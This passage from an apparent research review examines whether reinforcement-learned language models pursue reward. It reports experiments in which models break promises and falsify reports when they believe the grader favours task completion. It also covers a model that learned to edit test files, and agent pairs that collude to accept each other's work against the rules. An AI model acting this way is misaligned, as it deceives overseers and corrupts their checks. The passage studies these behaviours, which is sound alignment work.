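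They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, saved at different points in training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

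### Breaking a promise for the grader

Coding style is a matter of taste, so the researchers also tested a choice with more at stake. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition:

| Belief | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
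|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The model's belief that the grader wanted the task done multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, gave similar results.

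The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs. Making it believe that the grader rewards task completion left that rate roughly unchanged, while the opposite belief produced the large fall. This would make sense if the model already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

The fall to 9% is especially relevant to Turner's definition. In 91% of those runs, the late checkpoint gave up completing the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty, which looks a lot like choosing reward without a completed task. This isn't conclusive, because the documents also drew attention to honesty and the early checkpoint kept its promise in most runs too. The test didn't offer the model control of the reward signal.

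### What training a model to cheat did

Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems. The training rewarded any code that passed the tests, and the model learned to edit the test files. On one coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the same kind of training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points.

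Training to cheat seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader in general, at least on short coding tasks. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain the result, because the invented documents didn't mention test files and the outcome was which style of code the model used to write a list.

Other evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on an exploitable measure of success strengthened its grasp of that measure before it visibly began to cheat.

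### Limits of the belief experiment

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of promise-breaking don't apply to the model OpenAI released. The checkpoints also came from a single training run. The tasks were mostly short, and an agent might behave differently over several hours of work.

Fine-tuning a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly before and after fine-tuning. They did check whether the gap grew because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the growth. Differences in how convincing the documents were could bias the size of a gap, but are a weaker explanation for its growth, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

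The experiment also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, and the researchers' definition would count both as reward-seeking.

### What should happen when a source stops paying?

Withdrawing a reward can separate the accounts without changing any beliefs in training. Suppose a coding agent earned 3 points for each bug it fixed and 1 point for each page of documentation. It learned to spend nearly all its time on bugs. It may be pursuing points, it may want the bugs fixed, or it may have a habit of responding to bug reports in a certain way:

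| Change | Agent pursues points | Agent wants bugs fixed | Agent has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs stops paying | Writes documentation | Keeps fixing bugs | Keeps fixing bugs, for a time |
| Agent loses access to the code | Writes documentation | Looks for another way to get bugs fixed | Repeats its failed commands, for a time |
| No bugs remain, but submitting "fixes" still pays | Keeps submitting fixes | Stops | Keeps submitting fixes |

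Losing access to the code is the most informative change because each agent responds differently. The agent also has to know about the change. If nobody tells it that bug fixes no longer earn points, even an agent that pursues points should keep fixing bugs until it has enough evidence that they don't.

How long a habit lasts depends on how often the agent tries something else. Suppose it keeps learning after the change, with documentation paying 1 point and bug fixes nothing. If p is the share of its choices that go to documentation, the replicator equation from the earlier analysis of learning rules becomes

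dp/dt = η·p·(1 − p)

With a learning rate η of 0.01, an agent that starts at p = 1% takes about 460 choices to reach an even split, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 690. Neither agent is attached to fixing bugs. If training has ended, as it usually has when people use a language model, the policy doesn't change, so the habit can last indefinitely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make agents slower to give up. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), it made small language models more decisive but not more stubborn. The models had already learned a puzzle game from a player that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A model could fail to learn a useful but rare switch because it had seen too few successful examples. With four to eight times as much training, models learned some of the switches they had missed.

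### What rats and language models do

Psychologists test for habits by changing how much an animal values an outcome. In the classic version, described in *Predictive representations* (2024), a rat learns to work for food and then eats until it is full. The experimenter then lets it work again but withholds the food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. A rat that works because it wants food should stop, while a rat acting from habit should continue. Studies reviewed in *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) found that animals usually lose interest in a devalued reward, but those with extensive training often keep performing the action.

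In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on language models. They took a situation from a recorded task, replaced the instructions with those for a new task, and checked whether the model still took the recorded action, which no longer suited its instructions. Most of the models learned by imitating recorded examples, and in most settings they repeated the unsuitable action more often as training went on. One 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning showed the same pattern.

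In one case, a model correctly restated its new task, which was to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. An agent pursuing either the new task or a high score would have gone to the safe, so the best explanation is a habit triggered by the surroundings.

Larger models do this too. In a set of household tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the whole task description with "xxxx", and GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81% of its responses, although it could have asked what to do. It acted almost every time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, but 29% of the time when it had a choice to make.

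### Told that the reward has stopped

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, withdrew a reward from pairs of language-model agents. Each agent checked code and accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rules allowed acceptance only after reading the partner's complete log, but the log was always too long to send. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, so accepting without the log usually earned them points. Cahyono waited until both partners had accepted in two episodes, saved their history, and restarted from that point under different conditions.

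The table shows how often both partners broke the rule by accepting:

| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed reward to start the behaviour but not to maintain it. This is weak evidence against reward-seeking because they had no other source of points and lost nothing by accepting, so even a reward-seeker had no incentive to stop.

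Cahyono also tried deducting 10 points for each improper acceptance without explaining why, and the pairs still broke the rule in 66% to 100% of episodes. This is only slightly stronger evidence, because a correct verdict earned 10 points. Improperly accepting good work therefore now earned zero, apparently the same as wrongly rejecting it, so an agent sure its partner's work was good would have had nothing to gain by changing.

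When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs and planted faulty work, the agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they weren't just repeating their earlier behavior. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough evidence, and applied that belief until better evidence was available. Wiping their saved history removed the belief, so it was stored there and not in their trained parameters. The experiment covered only one game and only pairs that had already begun to break the rule.

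When agents keep training, whether a learned behavior persists depends partly on which past experiences they replay. In a simulation from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks first learned from people not to break rules, then trained in an environment that rewarded only task completion. A network that kept replaying all its earlier experience broke the rules 12% of the time after about 21 encounters with each situation. Other networks broke them more than 99% of the time within five encounters.

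None of these experiments offered a trained agent a second source that still gave reward. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a suitable design for a simple simulated agent. The agent could press a lever, which gave 1 point half the time, or take leisure, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving points and leisure became more rewarding, and the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed the lever. A version for language models could vary the length of training in the same way. Researchers would also need to tell some of the models about the change, because a model that seeks reward should switch as soon as it believes them, while one acting from habit should not.

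### Where the accounts conflict

Turner's description of the update allows for reward-seekers. If a model's reasoning about the grader leads to high-scoring answers, training can strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthens the ability to recognise rubbish. An agent may also act from habit in familiar situations and reason about the grader in others, which is why Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking for a particular kind of task. Matching and maximising describe only how an agent divides its choices, so any of these motives could produce either.

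Researchers disagree about how general reward-seeking becomes. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained by reinforcement learning learned many ways to cheat and developed a slight drive to use them. They cheated somewhat in tasks other than coding but showed almost no other bad behaviour. The paper interprets this as evidence that the models learned context-dependent strategies rather than a general disposition. Højmark and colleagues interpret their own results as a sign of a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

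The evidence doesn't yet strongly favour one reading. A model could care about its grader across many coding tasks and still behave well elsewhere, which would fit both sets of results. The promise-breaking test suggests that this concern for the grader can override honesty, but it also involved coding. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader in tasks unlike any in its reinforcement learning would show how far the tendency extends.
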